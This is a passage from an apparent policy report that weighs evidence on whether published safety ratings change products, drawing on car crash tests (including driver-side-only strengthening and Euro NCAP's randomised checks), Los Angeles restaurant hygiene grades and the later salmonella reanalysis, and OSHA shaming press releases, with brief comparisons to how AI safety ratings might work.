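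All this research involved IIHS staff or funding, so the institute was evaluating its own ratings. It had little reason to look hard for the most awkward alternative explanation, which is that careful people buy highly rated cars. Liu and colleagues, who are independent economists, did look for it, starting from the fact that a car can just reach the threshold for a better grade while an almost identical car just misses it. If only one gets an award and its drivers die less often, the difference is probably due to who drives it.

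They estimated that driving habits alone made drivers of cars with an IIHS award about 22% less likely to die. That is more than the 12% difference in the small overlap study, but one can't be subtracted from the other because the 22% is based on deaths per car built, which includes the effect of avoiding crashes, whereas the 12% is based on deaths among people who crashed. Age and sex are still poor measures of caution, so drivers may well account for some of the 12%. The 70% difference in side impacts is too large for driving habits to explain away.

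Liu and colleagues also found that the crash measurements still helped predict deaths after they accounted for driving habits, which is independent support for the tests themselves. Newer designs had lower death rates, but that trend disappeared once the economists accounted for measurements from the moderate overlap and side tests. Either the tests capture most of what makes a car protective, or carmakers improved little beyond what the tests measured, or both.

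Duong and Scott studied collisions in Texas and also found fewer deaths in award-winning cars. They report a reduction of about 160%, which is impossible, so their result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Whether publication caused the redesign

Even a rating that predicts deaths perfectly might not have changed how cars were designed. Makers might have strengthened their cars anyway because of new laws, cheaper materials or competition, with the tests only recording the improvement. Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, make the largest claim for crash tests, and it depends on ruling this out. They estimate that IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, about 3,600 of them through the small overlap test on the driver's side.

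For each year, they calculate the lives saved as

D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G),

where D is the number of deaths that year, E is the reduction in deaths that goes with a good rating, G is the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating, and G₀ is the share when the test began. Suppose 1,000 people died, a good rating cuts deaths by 20%, and the share of good cars has risen from 10% to 60%. The test then gets credit for 114 lives.

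That answer assumes the share would have stayed at 10% if nobody had published ratings. If it would have reached 35% anyway, the test saved only 57 people. The estimate shrinks in proportion to the improvement that would have happened without the test, and nobody can measure that improvement from crash records.

Schumacher and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by leaving out cars without certain features, such as side airbags, from about the time that federal rules began to encourage or require them. They also argue from timing, noting for example that NHTSA introduced its side-pole test for 2012 models, when about 90% of the cars IIHS had rated were already rated good in its side test. An NHTSA study of safety improvements from 1968 to 2019 was more cautious. Except for the first few years of NHTSA's own programme, it did not separately estimate how many lives either organisation's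 ratings had saved, because it had already counted the improvements under particular technologies.

The small overlap test is better evidence than the total. In 2016 IIHS was the only organisation running such a test, so no other rating could have pushed carmakers towards the same change. The carmakers' measurements also suggest that they designed for the ratings. Liu and colleagues found that some side-test results bunched just inside the limits between grades. Ten years later, more of them sat just inside the limit for the best grade.

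Makers evidently also saw little point in far exceeding the requirements for the best grade. With only four grades, buyers can't tell from the rating whether a car barely qualifies as "good" or easily does. Liu and colleagues simulated a finer scale and estimated that people would choose safer cars, which would reduce deaths by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year. They could not predict how much makers would then invest in safety, but thought makers were unlikely to cut investment enough to cancel the gain.

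Carmakers would care about ratings if ratings affected sales, and the first evidence on this came from dealers. Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after a good small overlap result than in the week before, according to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*. The institute also surveyed Subaru and Jeep dealers, as Cicchino (2013) describes in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*. Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise in sales of the Forester, which had done well. Sales of the Jeep Patriot, which had been rated poor, fell by only 2%.

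Dealers' own reports over such short periods are weak evidence. Duong and Scott measured the effect better by using the fact that IIHS changes its award requirements from year to year, so a car can win or lose the award without any change in its crash results. They used new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019 to compare sales while holding each car's test results constant.

An award raised a model's sales by about 11%, or from 0.6% to about 0.66% of the market for an average model. The same analysis showed no significant effect when it used requirements from earlier years, which no longer decided who won. Some of the 11% probably comes from advertising by makers and dealers after a win, but that makes no difference to a carmaker deciding whether to pay for a stronger cabin.

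This is r, the business value of a better score, in the inequality c < rΔ. If a model sells 100,000 cars a year and earns $2,000 on each, an award is worth about $22 million a year. Nobody outside the companies knows what a redesign costs, and the Texas study covers the overall award, not the small overlap test alone. But an incentive this large makes the carmakers' response unsurprising.

### The side that nobody tested

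The clearest and most embarrassing evidence that ratings changed car design comes from the IIHS small overlap test. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, since every car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. In 2016 it took seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings and crashed them on the passenger side (IIHS).

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
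| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The worst damage to the RAV4's cabin went 13 inches deeper on the passenger's side than on the driver's side. Its door came open, so in a real crash the passenger could have been thrown out. The Rogue's damage went 10 inches deeper on the passenger's side, and the pillar holding the door hinges tore off. Engineers who removed the bumper covers could see that these two cars were built differently on each side. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but were also weaker on the passenger's side, perhaps because the driver's side had thicker or stronger metal, which an inspection would not reveal.

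Some of the differences had innocent causes. The Encore's structure did equally well on both sides, but the car lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences for the Tucson and the CR-V were small enough to be ordinary variation between tests. The steering column and pedals may also brace the driver's side a little in any car.

Whether the rest counts as gaming depends on what the rating was meant to measure. The RAV4 did protect its driver, so Toyota had not faked anything, and IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars quickly. But a couple who read that the car had good small overlap protection would reasonably have assumed it protected them both. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

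If makers had strengthened their cars because of general progress in engineering, they would have had little reason to strengthen only the driver's side. IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Makers sell many of these models in countries that drive on the left, where other testers run the moderate overlap test on that side. The RAV4's right side was therefore strong in the crash that testers ran on that side but weak in one that they didn't. This pattern is hard to explain without the published ratings.

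In 2017, IIHS responded by starting to rate the passenger's side as well. In the first year, cars averaged 2.3 out of 4 there and 3.4 on the driver's side, according to Liu and colleagues. By 2023, nearly all the cars tested were rated good on both sides. The overall small overlap rating is now the lower of the two sides' ratings.

The benefit on the road seems small so far. Schumacher and colleagues credit the passenger-side test with saving about 185 lives, and found that a good rating was associated with only 3% fewer deaths among people wearing seat belts. A large difference in test scores may correspond to a much smaller difference in deaths.

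IIHS left the back seat out of its frontal tests for even longer, although its side test had included a passenger there. The moderate overlap test had used a single dummy, in the driver's seat, since 1995. In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy behind the driver to encourage carmakers to improve protection there too (IIHS (2025)). Each time, IIHS found a neglected part of the car and added it to the test. This works, but IIHS took five years to add the passenger's side and 27 to add the back seat to a frontal test.

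### How Euro NCAP made its tests harder to prepare for

Adding one test at a time is even less practical for automatic emergency braking, in which software detects a likely collision and applies the brakes. Tests can cover only a few of the enormous number of possible situations, and a carmaker can tune the software for those few. Michiel van Ratingen, who runs Euro NCAP, admitted that if a carmaker pays its engineers for five stars, "you optimise your vehicle to become five stars" (Smy, in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*).

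Euro NCAP's researchers changed small details of the standard tests by putting a parked car or traffic cones near the road, or by partly hiding the pedestrian. Some cars that had scored well in the standard test then braked much less effectively, as Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*. The research compared only a few vehicles, but it led Euro NCAP to change its rules from January 2026.

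The first change was a much wider range of test conditions. In the scenario where the car ahead suddenly brakes, the old test had four cases, all with the same speeds and point of impact. The new one has 11 combinations of speeds and seven points of impact. Euro NCAP divides the cases into a standard range and a harder extended range.

No laboratory could run every test case for every car, so the carmaker has to predict the results. Before testing begins, it gives each case a colour on a scale from green, which usually means the car avoids the collision entirely, to red. In the standard range, green earns full marks, yellow three quarters, orange half, brown a quarter and red nothing. Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the carmaker may support its predictions with simulations or state them without evidence.

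Euro NCAP then randomly picks three to five cases from the standard range of each scenario, and two from the extended range, for the laboratory to check. It skips any case for which the maker has already admitted a red result. Head-on collisions and some high-speed cases are too dangerous or difficult to stage, so the maker must send evidence for a random selection of them.

The laboratory also adds an unexpected variation, which Euro NCAP calls a robustness layer. The pedestrian might walk slightly faster, start closer to the car's path or cross at an angle, or a human driver might take over from the steering robot shortly before the collision. Euro NCAP picks one variation at random for each scenario. If the car does worse than its maker predicted, it fails, and the laboratory repeats the check without the variation.

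For frontal collisions and lane departures, about 80% of the points depend on the standard range, 10% on the extended range and 10% on the variations. A car can earn points for the variations only if it gets at least half the points in the standard range.

A maker that exaggerates can lose far more than the points for the case it got wrong. With three checks in the standard range, the car keeps this share of its predicted score:

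| Checks passed | Predictions from simulation | Predictions without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

To see why the last column is harsher, suppose a car deserves green in 80% of cases and red in the rest. An honest maker would predict this and get 80% of the points. A dishonest one could predict green everywhere. The chance of passing all three checks would be 0.8³, or 51%, and the chance of passing exactly two would be 38%. Without evidence, its expected score would be

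0.51 × 100% + 0.38 × 67% ≈ 77%.

On the milder scale, the occasional single pass would bring this back to 80%, and lying would not lower the score on average. On the harsher scale, if a share f of the predictions is false, lying multiplies the expected score by 1 − f². Lying therefore always lowers the expected score, but small exaggerations lower it very little. A maker that falsely claims green in 10% of cases would lose only 1% of its expected score. The loss is much larger when the true results are yellow or orange, because honest predictions would have earned partial marks.

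The weakest part of the reform is how it handles bad weather and poor visibility. Rain, fog, dirt and low sun are hard to reproduce on a track, so Euro NCAP relies mainly on carmakers' own data from real roads. In the test where a pedestrian steps out from the near side, six of the ten variations that count towards the score rely on such data, although Euro NCAP can ask to check some of them. A carmaker could also ignore the variations and still get about 90% of the points, though its cars would at least have to perform across a much wider range than before.

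Euro NCAP still publishes its rules and its ratings, and chooses only the particular checks at random. This is close to the best policy in Lazear's model when a tester can describe the kinds of fault in advance. Van Ratingen wants to take the same approach to crash protection. Instead of using one fixed speed and one fixed overlap, he says, "we will basically test whatever we think is interesting to test". The rules have been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell from crash records whether they prevent more collisions.

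### Where cars and AI models differ

A stronger cabin also helps in crashes that the tests don't cover. In Teoh and Lund's study, the rating of the car's structure was the best predictor of driver deaths, and cars with good side ratings generally did better in other types of crash too, though this may be partly because their drivers were more careful. The passenger's side of the RAV4 suggests that structural changes don't always help in untested crashes. A developer that trains a model to refuse a published list of requests has much less reason to expect the model to be safer with requests that aren't on the list.

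Emergency braking is a closer comparison to AI than car bodies are, since it is also software that must handle situations its makers never saw. Fixed, published tests worked well for car bodies for decades, but Euro NCAP found them inadequate for emergency braking about 12 years after it started rating those systems. Palao and colleagues expect the problem to grow as cars use AI that behaves less predictably and changes with updates.

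An attacker can also use a detailed report on an AI model's safeguards to find weak spots, whereas nobody can use the measurements of a Tesla Model Y's footwell to hurt its driver. Car ratings are therefore strong evidence that publishing grades can change products, but hardly any evidence about whether it is safe to publish the details of an AI test.

Car buyers also have an unusually good reason to care about crash ratings, because the ratings describe what would happen to them in a crash, and they care much less about the people they might hit. Heavier cars protect their occupants better but put everyone else at greater risk. Both American organisations leave the advantage of weight out of their frontal ratings, because a crash into a fixed barrier imitates a collision with a car of the same weight. Duong and Scott calculate that including weight would describe the buyer's risk more accurately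 but would lead people to buy heavier cars, and that the resulting deaths of other people would have an immediate cost of up to $215 million. The comparison with cars therefore suits children's chatbots, where the risk falls on the user, better than models that could help a stranger build a weapon.

Car ratings also last longer than AI ratings would. IIHS carries a rating over from one year to the next unless the maker significantly changes the design, and it never extends a petrol car's rating to the fully electric version (IIHS). Under the same rule, most AI ratings would soon expire because developers change their models so often.

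The hardest part of crash-test ratings to copy for AI is the record of deaths. In testimony to Congress for IIHS, Harkey credited NHTSA's crash databases with making much of the institute's research possible. Without them, nobody would know that a good side rating goes with a far lower risk of death, or that moving from acceptable to good in the small overlap test makes little difference to that risk. AI has no comparable count of people harmed by unsafe models. Even with good records, researchers needed 11 years to link the small overlap ratings to deaths, and by then an AI model would have been off the market for most of a decade.

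## What restaurant hygiene grades did to kitchens and to illness

Los Angeles County told restaurants to post hygiene grades in 1998. An influential study found that the grades raised inspection scores and influenced where customers ate. It also credited them with cutting hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20% almost at once, but other researchers later found that most of the fall probably came from the end of a salmonella outbreak. The findings on inspection scores and customers have held up better.

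### How Los Angeles came to grade its restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a grade card, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

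A restaurant started each inspection with 100 points and lost a fixed number for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The card showed the numerical score instead of a letter if it was below 70. The county closed any restaurant that scored under 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation.

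The criteria and grades were public, but inspection dates were not announced in advance. Restaurants were inspected about twice a year, mostly at random times. Publishing the criteria did little harm, because a restaurant that prepared by keeping its food cold and its utensils clean was doing what the inspection was meant to encourage. Publishing the dates would have done much more harm, because a restaurant could have cleaned up just for the visit. If a kitchen is clean on only half its working days, two random visits have a three-in-four chance of finding it dirty at least once, while two scheduled visits might both miss the problem.

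### What changed after the cards went up

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue for individual restaurants from sales-tax files, and hospital admissions across California. Matching the inspection and revenue records gave them 13,544 restaurants.

The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 during those three years, but most of the rise came from changes to the inspection itself. In July 1997 the county dropped a subjective part of the inspection, which added about eight points to the average score. A smaller change in March 1998 added about two more. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to compulsory grade cards. Every restaurant inspected after January 1998 got a card, so their estimate comes mainly from comparing the same restaurants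 before and after.

The evidence on revenue is better because inspection dates were random, so some restaurants got their first card months before others. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. Once display was compulsory, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, those with a B 0.7% more, and those with a C 1% less. An A was therefore worth about 5% more revenue than a B, or about $13,000 a year for a restaurant with average sales of $260,000. Raising a score from 91 to 99 brought in no extra revenue, because the card showed an A either way.

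The study became famous for its third finding, which was about hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of the state. Using a statistical model, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced admissions by 20%. The county had only 309 to 431 such admissions a year, so a 20% reduction was fewer than 90 people, but most people with food poisoning never go to hospital.

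The fall in illness also suggested that kitchens had become cleaner, even if inspectors had become more generous. Inspectors might have raised scores once a low one could drive customers away, and a large spike at exactly 90 suggested that they had. Jin and Leslie reasoned that if kitchens were no cleaner, illness should not have fallen unless customers had moved to restaurants that were already clean. They used revenue records to account for such moves and concluded that these did not explain the whole fall.

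They also had evidence that did not depend on hospitals. Violations in the building itself, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls, fell by 19%. An inspector cannot easily overlook a broken wall, because a colleague may notice it at the next visit and ask how long it has been there.

Restaurants had some reason to keep clean even before grade cards. Jin and Leslie's *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* finds that this incentive was stronger for restaurants that belonged to a chain or had many repeat customers, although franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's reputation without doing their share to maintain it. Grade cards still improved hygiene significantly.

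### The outbreak before the grades

The illness finding went almost unchallenged for 15 years, until a Stanford team tried to build on it by designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County. The team found that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, and wanted to know why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles.

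*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 27, covering 1983–2009. It also used the foodborne illness reports that California law requires from doctors and laboratories, which are more complete than hospital admissions. In 1995–1999, the county averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella but 1,701 confirmed cases.

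The longer records showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state, peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from contaminated eggs at a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so it included the fall in cases but not the sudden rise before it. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so the rest of the state was a poor comparison.

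Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues give the salmonella cases reported per 100,000 people in each county:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles starts grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

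In the first year of grading, the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County.

As a placebo test, the researchers then applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998. The model found an "effect" there of about the same size as in Los Angeles, even though none of those counties had changed its grading policy at the time. San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, but such an old policy cannot explain a sudden fall in 1998.

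### The missing term

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the model itself. Jin and Leslie had two comparisons: the rest of California, and admissions for digestive illnesses that do not come from food, such as ulcers. Let F be the change in admissions for foodborne illness after grading began and D the change for other digestive illness, both measured in logarithms. The effect of grading in Los Angeles (LA), using another region (C) for comparison, should be

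(F_LA − F_C) − (D_LA − D_C).

The original model left out a term that would have let F_C and D_C differ. If they have to be equal, they cancel out, which leaves

F_LA − D_LA.

The comparison region dropped out of the calculation, so the model effectively compared food poisoning with ulcers inside Los Angeles and counted any difference between their trends as an effect of the grade cards.

Foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in both Los Angeles and the rest of southern California, the comparison area. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the comparison area. The full formula gives an effect of 0.01, which is practically zero, while the shorter formula gives −0.27, a fall of about 24%.

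Restoring the term alone does not remove the effect. With the original years and the rest of California as the comparison, the estimate for compulsory cards shrinks from −0.31 to −0.20, which is still a statistically significant fall of about 18%. The effect disappears when the comparison is southern California, which had the same outbreak. It also becomes too small to distinguish from chance when the researchers add campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, so that salmonella counts for less.

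Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But the illness finding had been Jin and Leslie's main evidence that kitchens had really become cleaner. Without it, the main remaining evidence is the fall in building violations, which is decent evidence but comes from the same inspectors who gave the scores.

### Jin and Leslie's reply

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the decline in illness in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have reduced illness in neighbouring counties. A restaurant chain, for example, might have cleaned up all its kitchens in the region. If so, the rest of southern California would be a bad comparison.

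Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, replied that illness fell too early for the grades to explain it. Illness had been falling since 1994, and the model found an effect of the same size throughout southern California in the first three months of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's count, most Los Angeles restaurants had no card for most of that period because inspectors had not yet reached them. The grades were also unlikely to have reduced illness in San Diego, 120 miles away. If they did protect the whole region, the original study was unreliable because it assumed that areas without grades were unaffected.

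A fair comparison requires that illness in Los Angeles and northern California followed parallel trends before the grades, but adding data from 1993 and 1994 showed that it had not. Other causes of foodborne illness with comparable earlier trends did not show a 20% drop.

Jin and Leslie accepted that results that include the missing term are more trustworthy, and that Los Angeles and the rest of the south had similar trends. The two sides still disagree about why the trends were similar. The eggs explain the similarity much better than spillovers do, because they account for both the rise and the fall, and for the counties where grading had not changed.

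The grades may still have affected health. In the corrected comparison with southern California, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so a useful reduction of 5% or 10% could easily have gone undetected.

### When nearly every restaurant gets an A

Grades help customers choose only if restaurants get different grades. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, focusing on San Diego and New York. In San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947, eight of the 8,941 graded restaurants had a B in November 2011 and none had a C. Inspectors had given 703 restaurants a score of exactly 90, the lowest that earns an A, and only two an 89.

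A restaurant that aims for an A has no reason to do better than 90, which could explain some bunching there, but a kitchen cannot control its score precisely enough to explain 703 against two. More likely, inspectors overlook a violation when a restaurant would otherwise just miss an A, which is also the explanation Jin and Leslie preferred for Los Angeles. Some crash-test results also bunch just inside the limits between grades, but those are measured by instruments, whereas a restaurant inspector decides whether to write down the last violation, knowing how it will affect the owner.

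Familiarity may add to the pressure. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (2020) examined 336,208 Los Angeles inspections by 493 inspectors and linked inflation to repeated dealings between inspectors and restaurateurs. Sending a different inspector each time is an obvious remedy, but it would be harder to arrange for AI, where the few organisations that can test the most advanced models return to the same handful of developers.

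Officials can also inflate grades by lowering the required scores, which lets a restaurant get a better grade without improving its hygiene. Louisville, Kentucky, required a score of 93 for an A until 2010, then lowered the minimum to 90 and, later in 2011, to 85.

### Inconsistent inspectors in New York

New York City has required letter grades for restaurants since July 2010. Grades vary between restaurants, but Ho found that inspections were too inconsistent for a good score to meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. Grading also took inspectors away from more serious hazards because they had to spend time on disputes over grades.

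Part of the inconsistency comes from the order of an inspector's visits. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research in which inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection that day. At that rate, a restaurant inspected fifth would get about 12% fewer violations than if it had been inspected first. Each extra violation at one restaurant also raised the number cited at the next by 1.5%, as inspectors carried over their mood or their standards.

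Such noise misleads customers and weakens the incentive to improve. Suppose an A brings in $13,000 more a year than a B, as in Los Angeles. If every clean kitchen got an A and every dirty one a B, cleaning up would be worth $13,000 a year in sales. If 80% of clean kitchens and 70% of dirty ones got an A, cleaning up would raise the chance of an A by only 10 percentage points, so it would be worth $1,300 a year on average. Many owners would reasonably put off buying a new refrigerator.

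New York's timetable also made inspections easier to predict. After the 2010 reform, restaurants with a poor first result knew that they would be re-inspected between seven days and about a month later, and those with the worst scores knew that their next full inspection would follow in 90 to 150 days. *Fudging the Nudge* warns that owners can use such windows to plan a temporary clean-up. In Los Angeles and San Diego, a restaurant could pay for a re-inspection the next day. Re-inspection is fair to an owner who has fixed a fault, but the new grade then describes the kitchen at a time when its staff expected an inspector. A health department could let owners request a re-inspection and still choose the day at random.

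Despite these faults, the grades seem to have had some effect in New York. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, a study of the city's policy, found that restaurants complied better with food-safety rules but that the policy did not significantly increase sales. The sales finding is consistent with the Los Angeles result, because customers can move from a B restaurant to an A restaurant without spending more in total. But it suggests that the gain for Los Angeles restaurants as a group may not occur elsewhere.

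### Display by choice and by law

Los Angeles also provided a rough test of whether display has to be compulsory. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to adopt the rule. Until a city did, inspectors issued cards there, but restaurants chose whether to display them. Scores rose by 3.9% under voluntary display and 5.3% under compulsory display. If the theory of unraveling holds, voluntary display should work almost as well as compulsory display.

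Jin and Leslie warned against reading much into this. By the end of 1998 about 80% of the restaurants were in cities that had adopted the rule, so owners elsewhere probably expected it and prepared. Voluntary display also did less to separate good restaurants from bad ones. Restaurants with an A gained 3.3% in revenue, but the results for B and C restaurants were not statistically different. News reports had stressed that display was compulsory, so customers may have assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet.

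Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced restaurant hygiene grades in 2011 and kept them voluntary. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online.

The United Kingdom has both compulsory and voluntary display. Inspectors rate food businesses from 0 to 5, and every business gets a sticker. Display became compulsory in Wales in November 2013 and in Northern Ireland in October 2016, but is still voluntary in England. The Caterer, a trade magazine, once reported display rates of 89% in Wales, 87% in Northern Ireland and 55% in England. The English figure has since risen to almost three quarters, according to Food Safety News' *Upward trend of hygiene rating display continues in England* (2025), though more businesses say they display a rating than actually do.

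Some English businesses have also displayed the wrong rating. In 2024 the BBC visited dozens of premises in east London and found inaccurate scores at businesses from small restaurants to a Sainsbury's supermarket (Food Safety News' *Food hygiene rating probe prompts mandatory display calls*). Compulsory stickers would need checking too, but a missing one would be a reason for suspicion.

Ratings have improved in Wales under the compulsory scheme. After ten years, 71% of Welsh food businesses had the top rating and 96% had at least a 3, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Mandatory food hygiene rating display has driven drastic improvement among Welsh businesses*. Those figures don't include a comparison with England, where ratings may also have risen, and they could partly reflect lenient grading of the kind Ho found in San Diego.

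British ratings seem to reflect hygiene. A study whose abstract appears in barfblog's *Make it mandatory* linked inspection results to the microbes found in food samples from the same premises. The Welsh Government cites research showing that businesses with higher ratings are less likely to have outbreaks. This evidence shows that inspectors can tell clean kitchens from dirty ones, but not that displaying the ratings reduces illness.

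The British estimates of that benefit come from models. Fleetwood, Holland and colleagues (2023), in *Foodborne illness, hygiene scores, and the “switch effect”*, compared Wales and Northern Ireland with England to predict how compulsory display would affect health and the economy. The prediction can be useful, but it assumes that better scores lead to fewer illnesses, which the Los Angeles dispute put in doubt.

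### Whether fewer people fell ill

Evidence from New York is mixed. Ho found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness after letter grades began in 2010. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) later found that salmonella infections fell faster in the city than in the rest of New York State. That is encouraging, but a similar comparison was misleading in California, because a city's region had an outbreak that the rest of the state did not.

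The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Seattle and King County, which introduced grades area by area in random order. Handan-Nader and Ho report that the trial found no evidence of any health benefit, although it had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in illness. A smaller benefit remains possible, and grades might work better in another city, but there is now little reason to expect the 20% reduction that Los Angeles's grades became known for.

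Policymakers have relied heavily on that figure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie published their study, and someone cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. CityHealth, an American health advocacy group, recommends grading in its brief *A, B, or C?*, based on a later version of the figure, a 13.1% fall in admissions. Ireland's food safety authority recommended a national rating scheme in December 2026, but Whitworth (2026) reports in *FSAI backs display of food hygiene ratings* that the scheme is still years away from operating.

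Restaurants clearly respond to posted grades, since inspection scores rose in Los Angeles and compliance improved in New York. Customers respond too. In a New York survey cited by CityHealth, 81% of adults had seen a grade in a restaurant window, and 88% of those had considered it when deciding where to eat. People often overstate such things in surveys, but sales-tax records from Los Angeles show that some customers do act on grades. A city that adopts grades can be fairly confident that scores will rise and that some customers will move to better-graded restaurants, but it can't yet promise less food poisoning.

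Researchers would find it even harder to measure the benefit of AI safety ratings. They caught the mistake in Los Angeles by comparing it with Orange County, which had the same eggs but didn't grade its restaurants. A developer usually releases a model in many countries at once, and anyone can read a rating online, so researchers may have no similar place without ratings to use as a comparison.

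## What published scores did in hospitals, factories, mines and water supply

American laws have required companies to publish facts about their products since at least the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, according to a history by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil cited in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010). Several later rules applied only to some firms, or only above a cutoff, so researchers can compare firms subject to the rules with similar firms that were not.

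A firm with a bad published score can improve, change what it reports, or change whom it serves. Factories, mines and water suppliers broke fewer safety rules after publication. Heart surgeons turned away some of the sickest patients, and nursing homes neglected the kinds of care that the published scores left out. Dranove and Jin found no consensus on whether disclosure did more good than harm. They counted the fall in illness in Los Angeles as a success, but most of that fall probably came from the end of the salmonella outbreak.

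### Bad publicity for one company and its neighbours

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules in much of the United States, inspects under 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 it told its regional offices to send local newspapers and trade magazines a press release about any inspection that led to a large fine. David Michaels, who then ran the agency, called this "regulation by shaming". The cutoff for a press release was a fine of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, and only about 1% of inspections reached it.

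Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Companies fined just above it were probably much like those fined just below it, but were more likely to end up in the newspaper. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so companies had no reason to bargain for a fine just under it. Johnson then looked at other workplaces nearby in the same industry.

The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. Johnson (2017), an earlier draft of the paper, found that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces within five kilometres found 0.45 fewer violations on average. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of one press release:

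0.45 / 0.26 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection.

These workplaces would otherwise have averaged 2.36 violations, so violations fell by 73%. In other research, inspecting a workplace reduced later violations there by up to 48%. According to the published paper, OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The draft gave a minimum of 40, but that figure left out workplaces more than five kilometres away and those OSHA never inspected.

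The managers of neighbouring firms seem to have acted because of pressure from their workers. Compliance improved only where unions were strong, and the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) explains that bad publicity probably gives workers more leverage when they demand safer conditions. Violations that the press releases didn't name fell at least as much as those they did, which suggests that managers were not just learning which faults OSHA was looking for. Workplaces in other industries did not improve, however close they were.

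The evidence on accidents is weaker. In the draft, inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital were 47% less common near companies with fines above the cutoff. That is implausibly large, because crossing the cutoff produced an extra press release in only about a quarter of cases. Even if each extra release had prevented every serious accident nearby, the fall would have been roughly 26%. Such accidents are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

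### New readers for old information

Mining companies already reported their safety records to a federal regulator, which put them on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mining companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly those with publicly traded shares, to repeat the information in those reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires them to list violations, citations, legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports, and to file a separate notice when they receive certain serious safety orders.

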